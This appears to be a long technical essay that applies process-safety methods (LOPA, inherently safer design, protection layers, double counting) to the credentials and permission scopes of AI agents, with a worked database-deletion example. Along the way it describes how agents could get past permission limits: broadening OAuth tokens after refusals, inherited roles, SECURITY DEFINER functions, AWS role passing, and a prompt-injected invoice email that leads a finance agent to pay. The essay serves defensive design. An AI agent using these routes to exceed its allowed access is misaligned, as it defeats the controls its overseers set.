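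The rules on scope are looser. A server should specify which scopes a request needs, and the application should then request only those. If the server doesn't specify any, the application requests every scope on the server's published list. That list is supposed to contain only the minimum for basic use, but the Model Context Protocol's security guidance warns of servers that publish every scope, including ones such as `admin:*`. The guidance defends the fallback because a general-purpose application can't judge which scopes it needs, so the authorization server and the user should decide.

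A refusal can also lead to a broader token. If an agent with `files:read` tries to write a file, the server refuses and names `files:write` as the missing scope. An application acting for a user should then normally request a new token that combines the old scopes with the new one, and try again. The agent keeps the permissions it needs for other work, but the procedure has no step for giving up scopes later, so after a long session the token may cover everything the agent has needed at any point.

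The refusal therefore stops the action only if somebody declines the request for more access. The guidance recommends that servers ask for related scopes along with the missing one, to reduce the number of prompts. It also warns against bundling unrelated privileges to avoid future prompts, so a developer has to judge which scopes are related.

### Five levels of least privilege

Least privilege for an agent can mean more than a narrow token. Surapani and colleagues distinguish five levels, and the table applies them to the staging agent.

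| Level | What the company limits | Example for the staging agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tool list | Which tools the agent can see | It has a database tool but no email tool |
| Call | Whether the current step needs the tool | It cannot use the database tool while it is only reading documentation |
| Argument | The object, recipient, path or amount in a call | It can name only the staging database |
| Data | How much of the result reaches the model | It sees test orders without customers' names |
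| Delegation | What another agent receives from it | A helper that writes a report gets read access only |

A credential can enforce only some of these limits. A token's audience or a database role can restrict the argument to staging, and a separate token can restrict the helper, but the tool list is usually a setting in the agent's software. If a company removes the database tool but lets the agent run commands on a machine where the database password is stored, the agent can still connect to the database. Allowing a tool without restricting its arguments is also risky, because a single database tool may be able to do anything from reading one row to deleting every table.

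### Three ways production can survive

If the staging agent mistakenly tries to delete the production database, any of three protections could stop it. The agent may have no working credential for production, production may authenticate the agent but deny the command, or another program may block a command that production would have executed. Each protection can fail in a different way.

| Situation | What stops the deletion | What could defeat it |
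|---|---|---|
| No production credential is within the agent's reach | The agent cannot log in to production | Somebody leaves a key where the agent can find it, or production accepts logins without one |
| The agent has a credential, but production refuses the command | Production finds that the role lacks the permission | Somebody broadens the role, or the permission check has a gap |
| The credential permits deletion, but another program judges the command | That program blocks the command before it reaches production | The program misjudges the command, or the agent reaches production by another route |

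To confirm that no credential is within the agent's reach, the company must search the files, environment settings and password stores the agent can read, and check whether the agent could get a new token just by requesting one. It must also consider programs that act for the agent. Many companies keep the production password in a gateway, a separate program that forwards database commands. The agent never sees the password, but it can still delete the production database if the gateway forwards the command. The agent therefore still has production authority within reach, and the company relies on the gateway to block harmful commands.

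When the production system itself enforces permissions, it blocks a forbidden command regardless of why the agent sent it. A role without delete permission prevents a deletion whether the agent misread an error message or an attacker planted the command. The block remains until somebody changes the permissions or the software.

A program that judges permitted commands can use more information, such as the user's request and the agent's earlier steps. The research system Progent, for example, checks every tool call against written rules about the tool and its arguments. Surapani and colleagues compare six places for such checks, from a filter beside the model to the service itself. A check near the model can use more information about the task but is easier to bypass, while a check at the service is harder to bypass but often has access only to the credential. A sandbox, which restricts what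 a program can do on its computer, can stop an agent from erasing the disk but can't determine whether the user wanted a particular email sent.

Surapani and colleagues show why the service's own check may not be enough. In their example, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains an instruction to make a payment. The agent passes the instruction to a finance agent without mentioning that the user asked only for a summary, and the finance agent has a valid credential for payments. The payment service checks the credential and pays. Computer scientists call this a confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority uses it for somebody who should not have it.

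One response is to remove the general authority that an attacker could use. In an object-capability system, a program can act on a resource only through a specific reference that another program has given it. An agent with a reference to the inbox but not the payment service has no payment authority to misuse. Surapani and colleagues regard this as fundamentally different from checking each use of a broad credential. They found no agent framework that applies the approach all the way from the user to the tool. A reference to an entire email service would also still permit far more than sending one report.

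### When a limit is weaker than it looks

The most common weakness is probably a scope that is too broad for the task. Surapani and colleagues give the example of `email.send`, which doesn't specify the recipient or the content. A user may want the agent to send one report to one colleague, but the token allows it to send anything to anyone. Broad scopes can also include narrower ones, so a token marked only `write` may allow reading as well. Users and administrators have to know each service's rules to understand what they are approving.

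A quick check of an agent's permissions can miss the ones it inherits. In PostgreSQL, an administrator can make the agent's role a member of a group role such as `developers`, and the agent normally inherits the group's privileges. If somebody later gives the group permission to delete orders, the agent gains that permission too, although the list of privileges granted directly to its role still contains only SELECT. An auditor therefore has to calculate the agent's effective permissions from every role it belongs to, including PUBLIC, a pseudo-role whose privileges apply to everyone.

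A cloud identity can gain permissions indirectly. On AWS, an agent might lack permission to delete the production server but be allowed to start a new program and assign it an existing role. If that role can delete the server, the agent can write a program that does so, with the policy check working as designed at each step.

A role that can only read may still be able to change data by calling a function, a small program stored in the database. A command such as `SELECT archive_old_orders()` looks like a read, but the function might move or delete rows. PostgreSQL normally runs a function with the caller's privileges, so the deletion would fail. However, the function's owner can mark it SECURITY DEFINER, which makes it run with the owner's privileges. PostgreSQL lets every role execute a new function by default, so an agent with only SELECT could delete orders through a function written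 for another purpose, provided its role can access the part of the database that contains the function. Administrators can prevent this by revoking the default permission, but they have to know that the function exists.

The same problem can arise with scopes, because the service's developers decide which operations each scope covers. If a "read" scope includes an operation that marks messages as read or deletes old ones, a token with that scope will permit it. The developers can also change what a scope covers after the user has approved it. The Model Context Protocol's guidance warns against doing this without a new version of the scope.

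Permissions often last longer than the task that justified them. An agent may finish its work while its token is still valid, or a user may change the instructions halfway through. Surapani and colleagues note that a call may be appropriate as the first step of a task but not as the fiftieth. Asking the user to approve every step doesn't necessarily help, because people grow tired of the prompts and have the system remember their approval. Revoking the original token may not be enough either, because under Jones and colleagues' standard, a token obtained by exchange is not automatically linked to the original and can keep working.

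Finally, agents can combine permissions that look harmless separately. An agent that may read a confidential file and send email can leak the file, although neither permission is excessive for an office assistant. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) extends the point to groups of agents. One agent may have no access to sensitive data but be able to approve another agent's access, or it may write to a resource that another agent reads. For example, the staging agent might be able to edit a database script that a deployment agent later runs in production. A mistaken delete command in that script would run under the deployment agent's credential, and a review of the staging agent's role would find nothing wrong.

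## Which credential limits count as inherently safer design

Chemical engineers defined inherently safer design and protection layers for pipes, tanks and valves. Applying those definitions to a database role or an OAuth grant is an argument by analogy, so the resulting classification is a defensible judgment rather than a measured fact. The National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) gives the analogy some support by describing the strategies of inherently safer design as not specific to any industry.

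### The case for inherent design

An agent without permission to delete the production database can't delete it, even if it fails to detect that it is connected to production. A prompt instruction to leave production alone works only if the model follows it. In July 2026 guidance on agent identity, Microsoft warns companies not to rely on prompts in place of "hard authorization boundaries".

The definition of a hazard also gives some support for treating a narrow credential as inherently safer design. According to the National Academies, a hazard is intrinsic to a material or its conditions of use, so eliminating it requires changing one or the other. A narrow credential changes the conditions under which the agent uses the database, although an administrator can still delete the customers' records. That would probably qualify as second-order inherently safer design, which a CCPS book quoted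 in Chemical Facility Security News (2010) defines as reducing a hazard or making an accident less likely.

Finally, a narrow credential reduces the number of harmful commands that can take effect. This seems similar to Hendershot's suggestion to account for an inherently safer design by lowering the initiating event frequency.

The last argument proves little because protection layers do the same thing. A relief valve reduces the number of pressure surges that burst a vessel, but it is still a protection layer. The argument about detection is better but incomplete, because another program still has to detect forbidden commands even if the agent doesn't.

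### The case for a layer

A database's permission check performs all three functions that HSE requires of a protection layer. It detects the delete command, decides that the role lacks the privilege, and blocks the command before any rows are deleted. In Kletz's helium purifier, by contrast, no device has to examine the gas to keep the silica gel from burning.

The check can also fail. CCPS's glossary describes a demand as "an opportunity to act, and thus, to fail", and every forbidden command is a demand on the check. A developer may have left one operation unchecked, or the role may have inherited a permission from a group.

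An auditor can look for these faults. HSE lists four questions for auditing a layer: how its performance could degrade, what needs checking, how often to check it, and how to confirm that the checks are thorough and really take place. These apply to a database role with little change. Its performance could degrade if somebody added the role to a group with more permissions, so the role's effective permissions, including inherited ones, need checking. The company must decide the answers to the other two questions.

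The database checks every command, but only a forbidden command places a demand on the check as a safety function. A defender of the inherent-design view could argue that checking harmless commands too makes the check part of normal operation, not a safety device that responds to danger. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) does describe a "continuous mode", in which a safety function keeps the process in a safe state as part of normal operation. But it interprets a demand as a state or event that requires a response from the safety function, and only a forbidden command requires a refusal, so a check that runs thousands of times a day may face a demand only once a year.

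A better objection is that a layer has to prevent the accident on its own, and a refusal may not end the danger. Closing the inlet valve stops a tank from overfilling. But after PostgreSQL refuses a command, the agent may still be trying to rebuild the wrong database, and it may find another key or ask for a broader token. The permission check is therefore a complete layer against a delete command sent under that role, but only part of a layer against the agent deleting the production database by any route. HSE's guidance treats an incomplete layer as an improvement to another layer and gives it no separate credit.

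### Where the initiating event begins

Both cases depend on how the initiating event is worded. The permission check can count as a protection layer if the event is "the agent issues a destructive call." If the event is instead "production accepts a destructive call," the credential's benefit can appear only as a lower frequency of that event.

Both wordings are correct. Suppose the agent sends a stray delete command once every two years, and the check lets through one in a hundred. Production accepts a stray command once every 200 years. The analyst can enter 0.5 commands a year with a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01, or enter 0.005 a year. The result is wrong only if the analyst enters 0.005 and then multiplies by 0.01 again, which counts the check twice.

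HSE's independence rule leads to the same conclusion. Under this rule, a proposed protection layer that shares a component with the initiating event must be treated as part of that event. A destructive call that production has accepted has, by definition, already passed the permission check, so the check is part of the event.

The wording should often depend on the available data. HSE prefers figures from the operation under review or a similar one. A company that logs refused commands can estimate how often its agent issues them. If a company knows only how often agents elsewhere have destroyed data, its figure is a frequency for accepted commands and already reflects the credentials those agents held.

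An analyst could also start the scenario earlier, when the agent misreads an error message and plans to rebuild the wrong database. This allows more candidate protection layers, such as a filter on the agent's tool calls, but each must be independent of the cause. Primatech's *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA* points out that a safeguard may qualify for one scenario and not for another. A filter that judges commands with the same model the agent uses might stop an instruction planted by an attacker but repeat the agent's misreading of the error.

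The cause can also weaken the credential. Suppose an engineer, tired of permission errors, gives the agent an administrator's role, and the agent then retries the command that production had refused. The stray command helped cause the broad permission, so the analyst can't multiply their probabilities as if they were independent. Bridges and colleagues say that LOPA cannot be used when layers are not independent. The analyst then needs a fault tree or an event tree, which are diagrams that show how failures combine.

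### When an agent triggers the check every day

An agent that works all day may send forbidden commands far more often than anyone reviews its permissions. In that case, the probability of failure on demand is the wrong measure. CCPS's 2001 textbook covers this "high demand mode" in its chapter on initiating event frequency and has an appendix on scenarios with frequent initiating events.

King, in *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode*, shows why the PFD is then the wrong measure. Take a safety system that fails dangerously once in 25 years, or 0.04 times a year, and gets a test every year. A failure occurs on average halfway between tests, so it goes unnoticed for about six months. The system's PFD is therefore ½ × 0.04 × 1 = 0.02. For a simple system with a short test interval, King gives the accident frequency as:

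**H = λ × (1 − e^(−DT/2))**

Here λ is the system's failure rate, D is the number of demands a year and T is the time between tests in years. The table compares this formula with the usual LOPA multiplication, D × PFD. King works through the multiplication for 0.1 and 100 demands a year, and the other entries follow from the same figures.

| Demands a year | Accidents a year by multiplication | Accidents a year by King's formula |
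|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.04 |

The methods agree when demands on the safety system are rare, but when demands are frequent, multiplication gives more accidents than the system has failures. The accident rate from King's formula instead levels off at the system's failure rate.

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, explain the difference in terms of hidden failures. A system that rarely has to act can be broken for months without causing harm, so the analyst estimates how likely it is to be broken when a demand arrives. If demands arrive constantly, a failure may lead directly to an accident, so the analyst estimates how often the system fails. Similarly, if somebody mistakenly gives a database role delete permission on Monday, and the agent sends a forbidden command every day,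 the data may be gone by Tuesday, before a permissions review three months later could catch the mistake.

For a role, λ is mainly the rate at which people broaden it by mistake, and T is the time between reviews. King's formula fits imperfectly because software permissions tend to change when somebody adds a feature or reorganises a team, rather than at a steady rate like the wear on a valve. The ceiling still holds, because the check blocks every forbidden command while it is working.

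The boundary between low and high demand depends on which rule the analyst follows. Lundteigen and colleagues report that the process industry's standard sets it at one demand a year, while the 1998 edition of a related standard also called a function high-demand if demands came more than twice as often as tests. Suppose a company reviews a role every three months and the agent sends three forbidden commands a year. The role is in high demand mode by the once-a-year rule, but not by the test-frequency rule, which puts the boundary at eight, twice the four yearly reviews. King's formula doesn't need a boundary, so using it is probably safer than arguing about which mode applies.

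When demand is high, King says, the analyst can disregard how often the original causes occur and any layers that act before the demand reaches the safety system. Suppose an agent sends 100 forbidden commands a year and a filter stops 90 of them. In King's example, the accident frequency stays at about 0.04 a year, because with ten demands a year, almost every failure of the safety system still meets a demand before the next test. A better-behaved model wouldn't help either, unless it made forbidden commands rare. The company would do better to reduce mistakes in setting permissions, or to add a safeguard that works after the deletion, such as a backup the agent can't erase.

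In King's case study of an oil and gas project, a pressure safety system faced about 22 demands a year. If it failed, two mechanical devices and a factor of 0.2 remained. To meet the target of one accident in a million years, the system could fail up to 0.05 times a year. Mistakenly multiplying the demand rate by the probability of failure on demand (PFD) would have required a PFD of 0.0023, and so a more expensive system. This error overstates the plant's risk, whereas double counting understates it.

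This mistake may be easy to make. Thomas says in *High Demand, Low Demand, and Time at Risk* that most LOPA practitioners assume demands are rare. In the five sets of safety functions that King collected, 1% to 10% were in high demand mode. The sets were small, and they provide no evidence about software, where a program can send a hundred commands in the time an operator takes to open a valve.

But those hundred commands may not be a hundred separate demands. An agent that gets a permission error may repeat the command in a loop, and a check that blocks a command once will normally block the identical command a second later. The analyst should count separate episodes, not log lines.

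Refusals can also serve as tests. Lundteigen and colleagues calculate that, for a flare system with 20 demands a year, a PFD-based analysis would require about 36 tests a year, which they consider unrealistic. They propose giving credit for successful responses to real demands as well as for scheduled tests. A company that logs refused commands could do this with little effort, but each refusal is evidence only about the operation it blocked. A refused `DELETE` doesn't show that the credential is also blocked from calling a stored function that can remove the same rows with its owner's permissions.

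*High/Continuous Demand Hazardous Scenarios in LOPA*, an AIChE conference paper, points out that one scenario can contain safeguards of both kinds. A database role might have to block a forbidden command every day, while the backup is needed only after the role has failed. The analyst would enter the role's failure rate as the initiating event frequency and give the backup an ordinary PFD. The role's benefit is then counted in the initiating event, where Hendershot would put some inherently safer designs. But it is counted there because of how often the agent sends forbidden commands, and the role is no harder to defeat as a result.

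### Defeating a limit without changing the process

Under Hendershot's strict test, which the CEP article repeats, a design is inherently safer only if nobody can defeat it without changing the process. CCPS's glossary similarly requires the reduction to be "permanent and inseparable". Workshop slides by Chilworth Technology (2008) use a slightly weaker test, that nobody can *easily* defeat the safety feature without fundamentally altering the process or plant.

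A read-only role fails all three versions. An administrator can add delete permission with one short command, and the agent will keep producing the same reports from the same tables. Most OAuth scopes also fail, because a user can approve a broader scope without changing the task.

The test concerns what else would have to change if someone removed a limit, so software can pass it even though people can edit all of it. The objection that editable software can never be inherently safe has some force, but people can also edit a chemical process. An engineer could bring back the flammable solvent that water replaced, but the plant would then need a different recipe. Similarly, a company could give an agent on an isolated network access to production, but it would need to build a connection between them. An administrator can widen a role in a few seconds without changing anything else.

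Microsoft describes how this can happen gradually. A team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because its job seems to involve only reading. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, which requires write access. Redesigning the role would take longer, so the team grants more access than the new task needs. The process did change in this example, but the team had no reason to notice that the permission grew by more than the change required. Microsoft calls the pattern common but gives no figures for it.

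A role that fails the strict test can still be a good protection layer. Primatech lists seven attributes that CCPS has proposed for layers, including management of change and access security, which means controls that make unauthorized or accidental changes less likely. Neither would be needed if engineers expected layers to be unchangeable. For an agent's role, these two attributes mean restricting who can widen it, excluding the agent itself from that group, and recording each change.

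### Classifying seven limits

The table applies these arguments to seven common limits. Every entry assumes the same initiating event: the agent, using a login that production accepts, sends a command to delete production data. Some limits could be classified differently for a different event.

| Limit | Classification | Where the benefit goes | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| No production credential in reach | Inherently safer design in the broad sense | Lower initiating event frequency | The agent has no login to misuse, but a misplaced key would restore the danger |
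| Read-only replica | Inherently safer design against deletion | Lower initiating event frequency, or no scenario if the agent cannot reach the live database | Changes pass from the live database to the copy and never back |
| Read-only role on the live database | Protection layer | PFD, or failure rate if demands are frequent | The database must refuse each delete command, and an administrator can easily widen the role |
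| Narrow OAuth grant | Protection layer | PFD, or failure rate if demands are frequent | The service must check the token's scope correctly on every request |
| Short-lived token | Neither, against the agent's own mistakes | Usually no credit | It limits when the agent can act, but not what it can do |
| Elevation on approval | Protection layer if an independent person judges the request | PFD of the approval | Automatic approval would stop nothing |
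| Argument-level policy at run time | Protection layer | PFD, or failure rate if demands are frequent | A program must judge each call and can misjudge it |

If an agent can't reach production credentials, the database only has to reject a program that can't log in, whereas a read-only role requires it to distinguish the agent's good commands from its bad ones. Withholding production credentials still relies on a login check, but the same check blocks everyone else without credentials, and a fault in it would be a separate cause for the company to analyse.

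Proving that no credential is in reach is hard. Parisel cites a result by Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman on whether a program could ever acquire a given permission through a series of allowed steps. This is generally difficult to decide unless the designer restricts how permissions can change. A company that has searched the agent's files can therefore claim a lower frequency for the scenario, but it should be reluctant to remove the scenario from its LOPA. Isolating the agent's network would make the claim that no credential is in reach more credible.

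A replica is a copy of a database that continually receives the changes made to the original. An agent that only analyses orders can use the replica, where a delete command cannot remove the original orders. This comes closest to Kletz's idea of substitution, though it depends on how the company sets up the replica. PostgreSQL's standard replication method copies roles along with the data, so the agent's login may also work on the live server. The company needs to block the agent's access to that server or limit its role there too.

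A classification applies to only one scenario at a time. The replica, for example, may hold every customer's name and address, so it offers no protection against an agent that leaks them. The CCPS definition of first-order design that Chemical Facility Security News quotes includes the same warning, that eliminating one hazard may increase, decrease or not affect the others.

If an OAuth service uses one piece of code to check both the scope and the audience of a token, the two checks should count as one layer, because a bug that skips the code defeats both. Bridges and colleagues describe companies making a similar mistake when they count a safety system with two sensors and two valves but a single controller as two systems. This gives a lower calculated failure probability, but it leaves out the shared controller and the faults that could affect both sensors or both valves.

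A short-lived token resembles an enabling condition, since it must be valid for a command to do harm. If a production token is valid for 1% of the year, multiplying the frequency of harmful commands by 0.01 gives too low an estimate, because an agent obtains a token when it is about to act, so its mistakes are concentrated in the periods when the token works. Bridges and colleagues give a similar example of a heated water pipe in Houston that loses power once a year. Freezing weather lasts about one week in 52, but it also causes some power failures, so the pipe freezes more often than the 0.02 times a year that multiplication gives. The 1% is a better guide to the danger from a thief who finds the token in an old log, because the time of that discovery has little to do with the agent's work.

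The credit for elevation on approval depends on the person who approves. The HSE guidance credits an operator's response to an alarm in the ordinary control system with reducing risk by at most a factor of ten, which suggests a PFD no lower than 0.1 for a person who reads an approval request. Bridges and colleagues would give no credit for a human response that the company has not tested, and would count each work group only once in a scenario. An engineer who gave the agent its mistaken task should not also count as the independent approver.

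While an approval overrides a role, that role gives no protection, like a relief valve behind a closed shut-off valve. If the agent holds an elevated role for 2% of the year, the ordinary role gives no protection during that time. Its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is then at least 0.02 if stray commands are spread evenly over the year, and higher if they occur mostly during elevated work.

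A run-time policy needs the strongest evidence of independence, because it often runs near the agent and may read the same misleading text. A fixed rule that blocks any delete command naming production is easier to credit than a second language model that decides whether the command seems reasonable. HSE's guidance credits automatic protection with at most a tenfold reduction in risk if it doesn't meet the process industry's safety standard. The same cap would be a sensible starting point for a run-time policy whose failure rate nobody has measured.

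### How guidance for agents files least privilege

Official guidance on agents tends to treat least privilege as an identity and access matter, without classifying it as inherently safer design or a protection layer. Neither the NIST draft concept paper nor the joint guidance from six national agencies needs a LOPA classification for its purpose, because an administrator can narrow a role without one.

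Microsoft's more detailed guidance recommends giving each agent its own identity and a named owner, roles that match small tasks, a list of approved tools, and logs that show who authorized each action. It describes the purpose of these controls as reducing the potential impact of an agent's actions, which in LOPA would suggest a less severe consequence. But many of them make a harmful action less likely to succeed, without making it less severe if it does. For example, separating the role for reading from the role for writing lets the database refuse a stray deletion, and requiring approval for an export adds a human decision.

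Some of Microsoft's recommendations deserve no direct credit. A log of the agent's actions can't prevent a deletion, although the company needs it to estimate how often the agent sends forbidden commands and how often production rejects them. Quickly revoking a credential could stop an agent copying files over several hours, but a command that deletes a database may finish before anyone notices. In the deletion scenario, revocation would therefore fail HSE's requirement that a layer act in time.

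Microsoft also advises companies to "scope everything and do it multiple times", by resource, by type of data and by operation. This is good advice for an administrator, since one limit may block an action that another allows. But if all three limits are lines in the same policy, one administrator could remove them together, so an analyst who gave each a probability of failure on demand of 0.1 and claimed a thousandfold reduction in risk would overstate the protection.

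The guidance comes closer to LOPA's idea of independence on what happens after an agent calls a tool. Microsoft recommends that each downstream service check the agent's identity, role and scope again rather than assume the program coordinating the agent has done so. If the services rely on that program, a single error in it can defeat every apparent check. Separate checks remove that dependence, but they can still fail together if they all read their permissions from one central role that is too broad.

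## Double counting: industrial audits and a worked example

An analyst who counts a safeguard twice usually enters it under two names in two parts of the worksheet, and each entry looks reasonable on its own. Reviewers in Britain found such errors in studies of fuel tanks after the Buncefield explosion. Counting an agent's credential twice can make the loss of a production database look a hundred times rarer than it is.

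### Errors in the fuel-depot studies

After Buncefield, companies that run British fuel depots sent HSE their LOPA studies of tank overflows. Chambers, Wilday and Turner of the Health and Safety Laboratory examined 15 of these studies for HSE, seven in detail, in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (2009). They worked only from the documents the companies had submitted and did not name the companies.

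Company G's audit had the clearest case of double counting. The company filled two tanks through a pipeline from a processing plant, and an automatic gauge measured the level in the tanks and raised an alarm when the level got too high. The company listed failure of this gauge as an initiating event that occurs 0.5 times a year. It also claimed the gauge's alarm, together with the operator's response, as a protection layer with a PFD of 0.3. As at Chambers' fictitious depot, the alarm is useless when the gauge has failed. Company G also listed as causes a faulty level instrument (0.2 a year) and an operator who fails to monitor the tank (0.05 a year), although the alarm layer needed both the instrument and the operator.

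The causes Company G listed, including a faulty inlet valve at 0.2 a year, added up to 0.95 a year. Besides the alarm, it claimed a PFD of 0.4 for a manual shutdown and 0.42 for an automatic valve trip, and its conditional modifiers came to 0.04. Multiplying the 0.95 by these three factors and the alarm's PFD gives about 0.0019 accidents a year. If the alarm gets no credit against the three causes that disable it, the result is about 0.0054, nearly three times as high.

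The conditional modifiers were a bigger problem. They included factors of 0.2 for staff training and 0.5 for the fire alarm and emergency procedures, and Chambers and colleagues said neither belongs in a LOPA. Training presumably already affects how often operators make mistakes, so a separate factor for it counts its benefit twice. Removing both factors raises the result another tenfold, to 0.054 a year, or about once in 18 years.

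These errors probably didn't change what Company G did. The reviewers thought its figure for gauge failures was too pessimistic, which partly offset the double counting, and the company recommended a new automatic safety system anyway. Company F's case is more worrying. It listed gauge failure as a cause occurring 0.1 times a year, then claimed the control system, its alarms and the operator as a single layer with a PFD of 0.1, without specifying which parts of the system it meant. It recommended no new safeguards. The reviewers concluded that a corrected study could call for an automatic safety system, though double counting was only part of the reason because the study had other faults. HSE staff told them that the company had since decided to install one.

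Some companies took credit for low staffing several times. They used it to argue that nobody was likely to be near the tank, and again to argue that an explosion was unlikely to kill anyone. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that someone is nearby. An analyst who enters 0.1 for this, and another 0.1 for the chance of a death because so few people are around, makes a fatal explosion look ten times rarer than it is. According to Chambers and colleagues, low staffing also indirectly affected the companies' estimates of whether anyone would detect an overflow, which is odd because a site with fewer staff is presumably less likely to notice one.

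In 11 of the 15 studies, the company also relied on two alarms that each needed an operator to respond. At "Company E", the same operator apparently answered both, and the reviewers said the company should drop one of the two layers.

Several studies split an initiating event into steps and multiplied their probabilities as if the steps were independent, which can give a very low frequency. Across the 15 studies, the total frequency of initiating events ranged from 0.000235 to 11.8 a year. The depots handled different fuels and filled their tanks in different ways, but that can hardly explain a 50,000-fold difference. Only one study tested how much its conclusion depended on its assumptions.

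The review doesn't report how many of the 15 studies contained double counting, so we don't know how common the error is. The review does show that professionals make it, since consultants carried out most of the studies. They were also analysing a familiar accident with a few well-known causes. A company analysing an AI agent has less experience to draw on.

### Rules for shared parts and cross-checks

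HSE's guidance for fuel depots came out later in 2009 and drew on this review. Its list of common failings includes "double counting of benefit from human tasks". The main remedy it gives is to treat a layer as part of the initiating event if the two share a component. If two layers share a component, the analyst should merge them.

The rule applies to each cause separately, so an analyst could still credit Company G's alarm against a faulty inlet valve. HSE applies the same principle to conditional modifiers. If a modifier depends on a protection layer or on another modifier, the analyst should claim the reduction only once, where it fits best.

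Cross-checks show why the guidance leaves this choice to the analyst. Before a transfer starts, a second person may confirm that the right valves are open. This prevents some transfers to the wrong tank, so the analyst can use a lower estimate for the frequency of that error. During the transfer, someone may measure the tank level by hand. This could reveal a stuck gauge or a wrong tank in time to stop the flow, so the analyst can count it as part of a protection layer. In both cases, the check must be independent and effective, a written procedure must require it, and the company must keep records of it.

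HSE warns that cross-checks often achieve less than people expect. A checker who asks a colleague which valve to inspect may correctly confirm that the wrong valve is open. A checker who works from the same incorrect instructions will probably make the same mistake. The person being checked may also take less care, trusting the checker to catch errors.

Double counting continued after the guidance. HSE asked for new studies from the 50 British sites with tanks of this kind, and *A discussion of some common pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) describes what reviewers found in those studies. Some companies still took credit for a gauge's alarm when the gauge itself had failed. Others still used low staffing to justify two conditional modifiers.

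One company had a second operator confirm the gauge reading by measuring the tank by hand. It assumed that each operator would be wrong one time in 1,000, multiplied the two figures, and claimed that both would be wrong one time in a million. Chambers and Pearson objected that people who work together at the same site tend to influence each other, so their errors aren't independent. They also considered one error in 1,000 optimistic even for a single operator, since the company had taken the figure from a generic table without evidence from its own site.

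An AI company would repeat this mistake if it multiplied the error rates of an agent and a reviewing model that had both read the same misleading ticket.

### Splitting one safeguard into two

A plant can look much safer on paper if it counts one automatic safety system as two, the mistake that Bridges and colleagues describe. Suppose a system has two sensors, two valves and one controller. Each sensor and each valve fails on 2% of demands, and the controller fails on 0.5%. The system fails if both sensors fail, both valves fail or the controller fails, so its PFD is roughly:

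**0.02² + 0.02² + 0.005 = 0.0058**

An analyst who treats it as two separate systems gives each one a sensor, a valve and a controller. Each then has a PFD of about 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.005 = 0.045, and multiplying the two gives 0.002. The plant appears nearly three times safer although nobody has changed any equipment. The real PFD is probably higher than 0.0058, because one bad calibration could affect both sensors.

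Companies can also split a system into components when it appears as a cause. Under the industry standard, they can't claim that an ordinary control system has a dangerous failure less often than once in 100,000 hours. Chambers and Pearson found companies claiming a lower rate for a single component. They give the example of a sensor, a controller and a valve that fail 3.5, 1.5 and 5 times per million hours. Each fails less often than the limit, but the system fails if any one of them does, so together they cause ten failures per million hours, which is exactly the limit.

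Leaving out a part that can defeat a safeguard, such as the shut-off valve beside a relief valve, also makes the safeguard look more reliable than it is. If the relief valve fails on 1% of demands and the shut-off valve is closed 4% of the time, the combination fails about 5% of the time. Even a perfect relief valve would only reduce this to 4%. Bridges and colleagues similarly complain that the usual calculation for automatic safety systems covers the instruments but not the chance that someone has left the system in bypass.

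A plant can justify a lower PFD by making its shut-off valves more reliable, for example by fitting switches that prevent the plant from starting unless the valves are open. Similarly, a company could have a separate program compare an agent's effective permissions with an approved list before each session, and refuse to start the agent if they are too broad. Without such a check, the credential's PFD has to include the chance that somebody has widened the role and forgotten about it.

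### The production database with numbers

The calculation below puts numbers on the database example. All of them are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic easy, not estimates for a real agent.

Suppose an agent tries to delete production data ten times a year. Its narrow credential lets 1 in 100 attempts through, perhaps because the agent calls a stored function that runs with the function owner's permissions. (If the main danger were a role that somebody had widened unnoticed, then with ten attempts a year we would use the role's failure rate instead.) Production holds any deletion that gets past the credential until an engineer approves it, and the engineer wrongly approves 1 in 10. If the deletion goes ahead, the company tries to restore the data from a backup, and the restoration fails 1 time in 10. The company will tolerate a permanent loss of its customers' records once in 10,000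 years, or 0.0001 times a year.

The analyst can count the credential as a protection layer:

**10 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 a year**

Or the analyst can define the initiating event as a deletion that has already got past the credential. This happens 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 times a year, and only the approval and the backup remain:

**0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 a year**

Both calculations give one loss in 1,000 years, which is ten times too often. The company needs another independent layer with a PFD of 0.1, or an equivalent improvement to one it already has.

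Now suppose that one team calculates the 0.1 and passes it to a second team under the heading "destructive commands per year". The second team sees a narrow credential on its list of safeguards and enters a PFD of 0.01 for it:

**0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001 a year**

The result is one loss in 100,000 years, which seems to beat the target by a factor of ten. The company would conclude that it needs no more safeguards.

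| Where the analyst counts the credential | Initiating event frequency | PFD entered for the credential | Losses a year | Meets 0.0001? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a protection layer | 10 | 0.01 | 0.001 | No |
| In the initiating event frequency | 0.1 | None | 0.001 | No |
| In both places | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | Apparently |

The error is larger when the credential is more effective. Counting a PFD of 0.01 twice understates the risk by a factor of 100, and counting a PFD of 0.001 twice understates it by a factor of 1,000. A company that has worked hard to narrow its agents' permissions would therefore understate its risk by the largest factor.

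The error is also larger than the method's expected uncertainty, which Bridges and colleagues put at about a factor of ten in either direction. They consider any calculated frequency below 0.0001 a year meaningless, because mistakes by the people who run and maintain the plant will outweigh everything else at that level. An analyst who followed this rule would be suspicious of 0.00001 even before finding the double counting. The rule is less helpful if the company has fewer safeguards. Without the backup, double counting would give 0.0001 instead of 0.01, which would not look suspicious because it isn't below the cutoff.

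There is some reason to prefer counting the credential as a layer. Chambers describes LOPA as starting from the frequency of initiating events without any risk reduction, which here means the ten attempts. Counting the credential as a layer also lets the company see what it contributes. But the company may have records only of deletions that succeeded.

### Logs from agents that were already restricted

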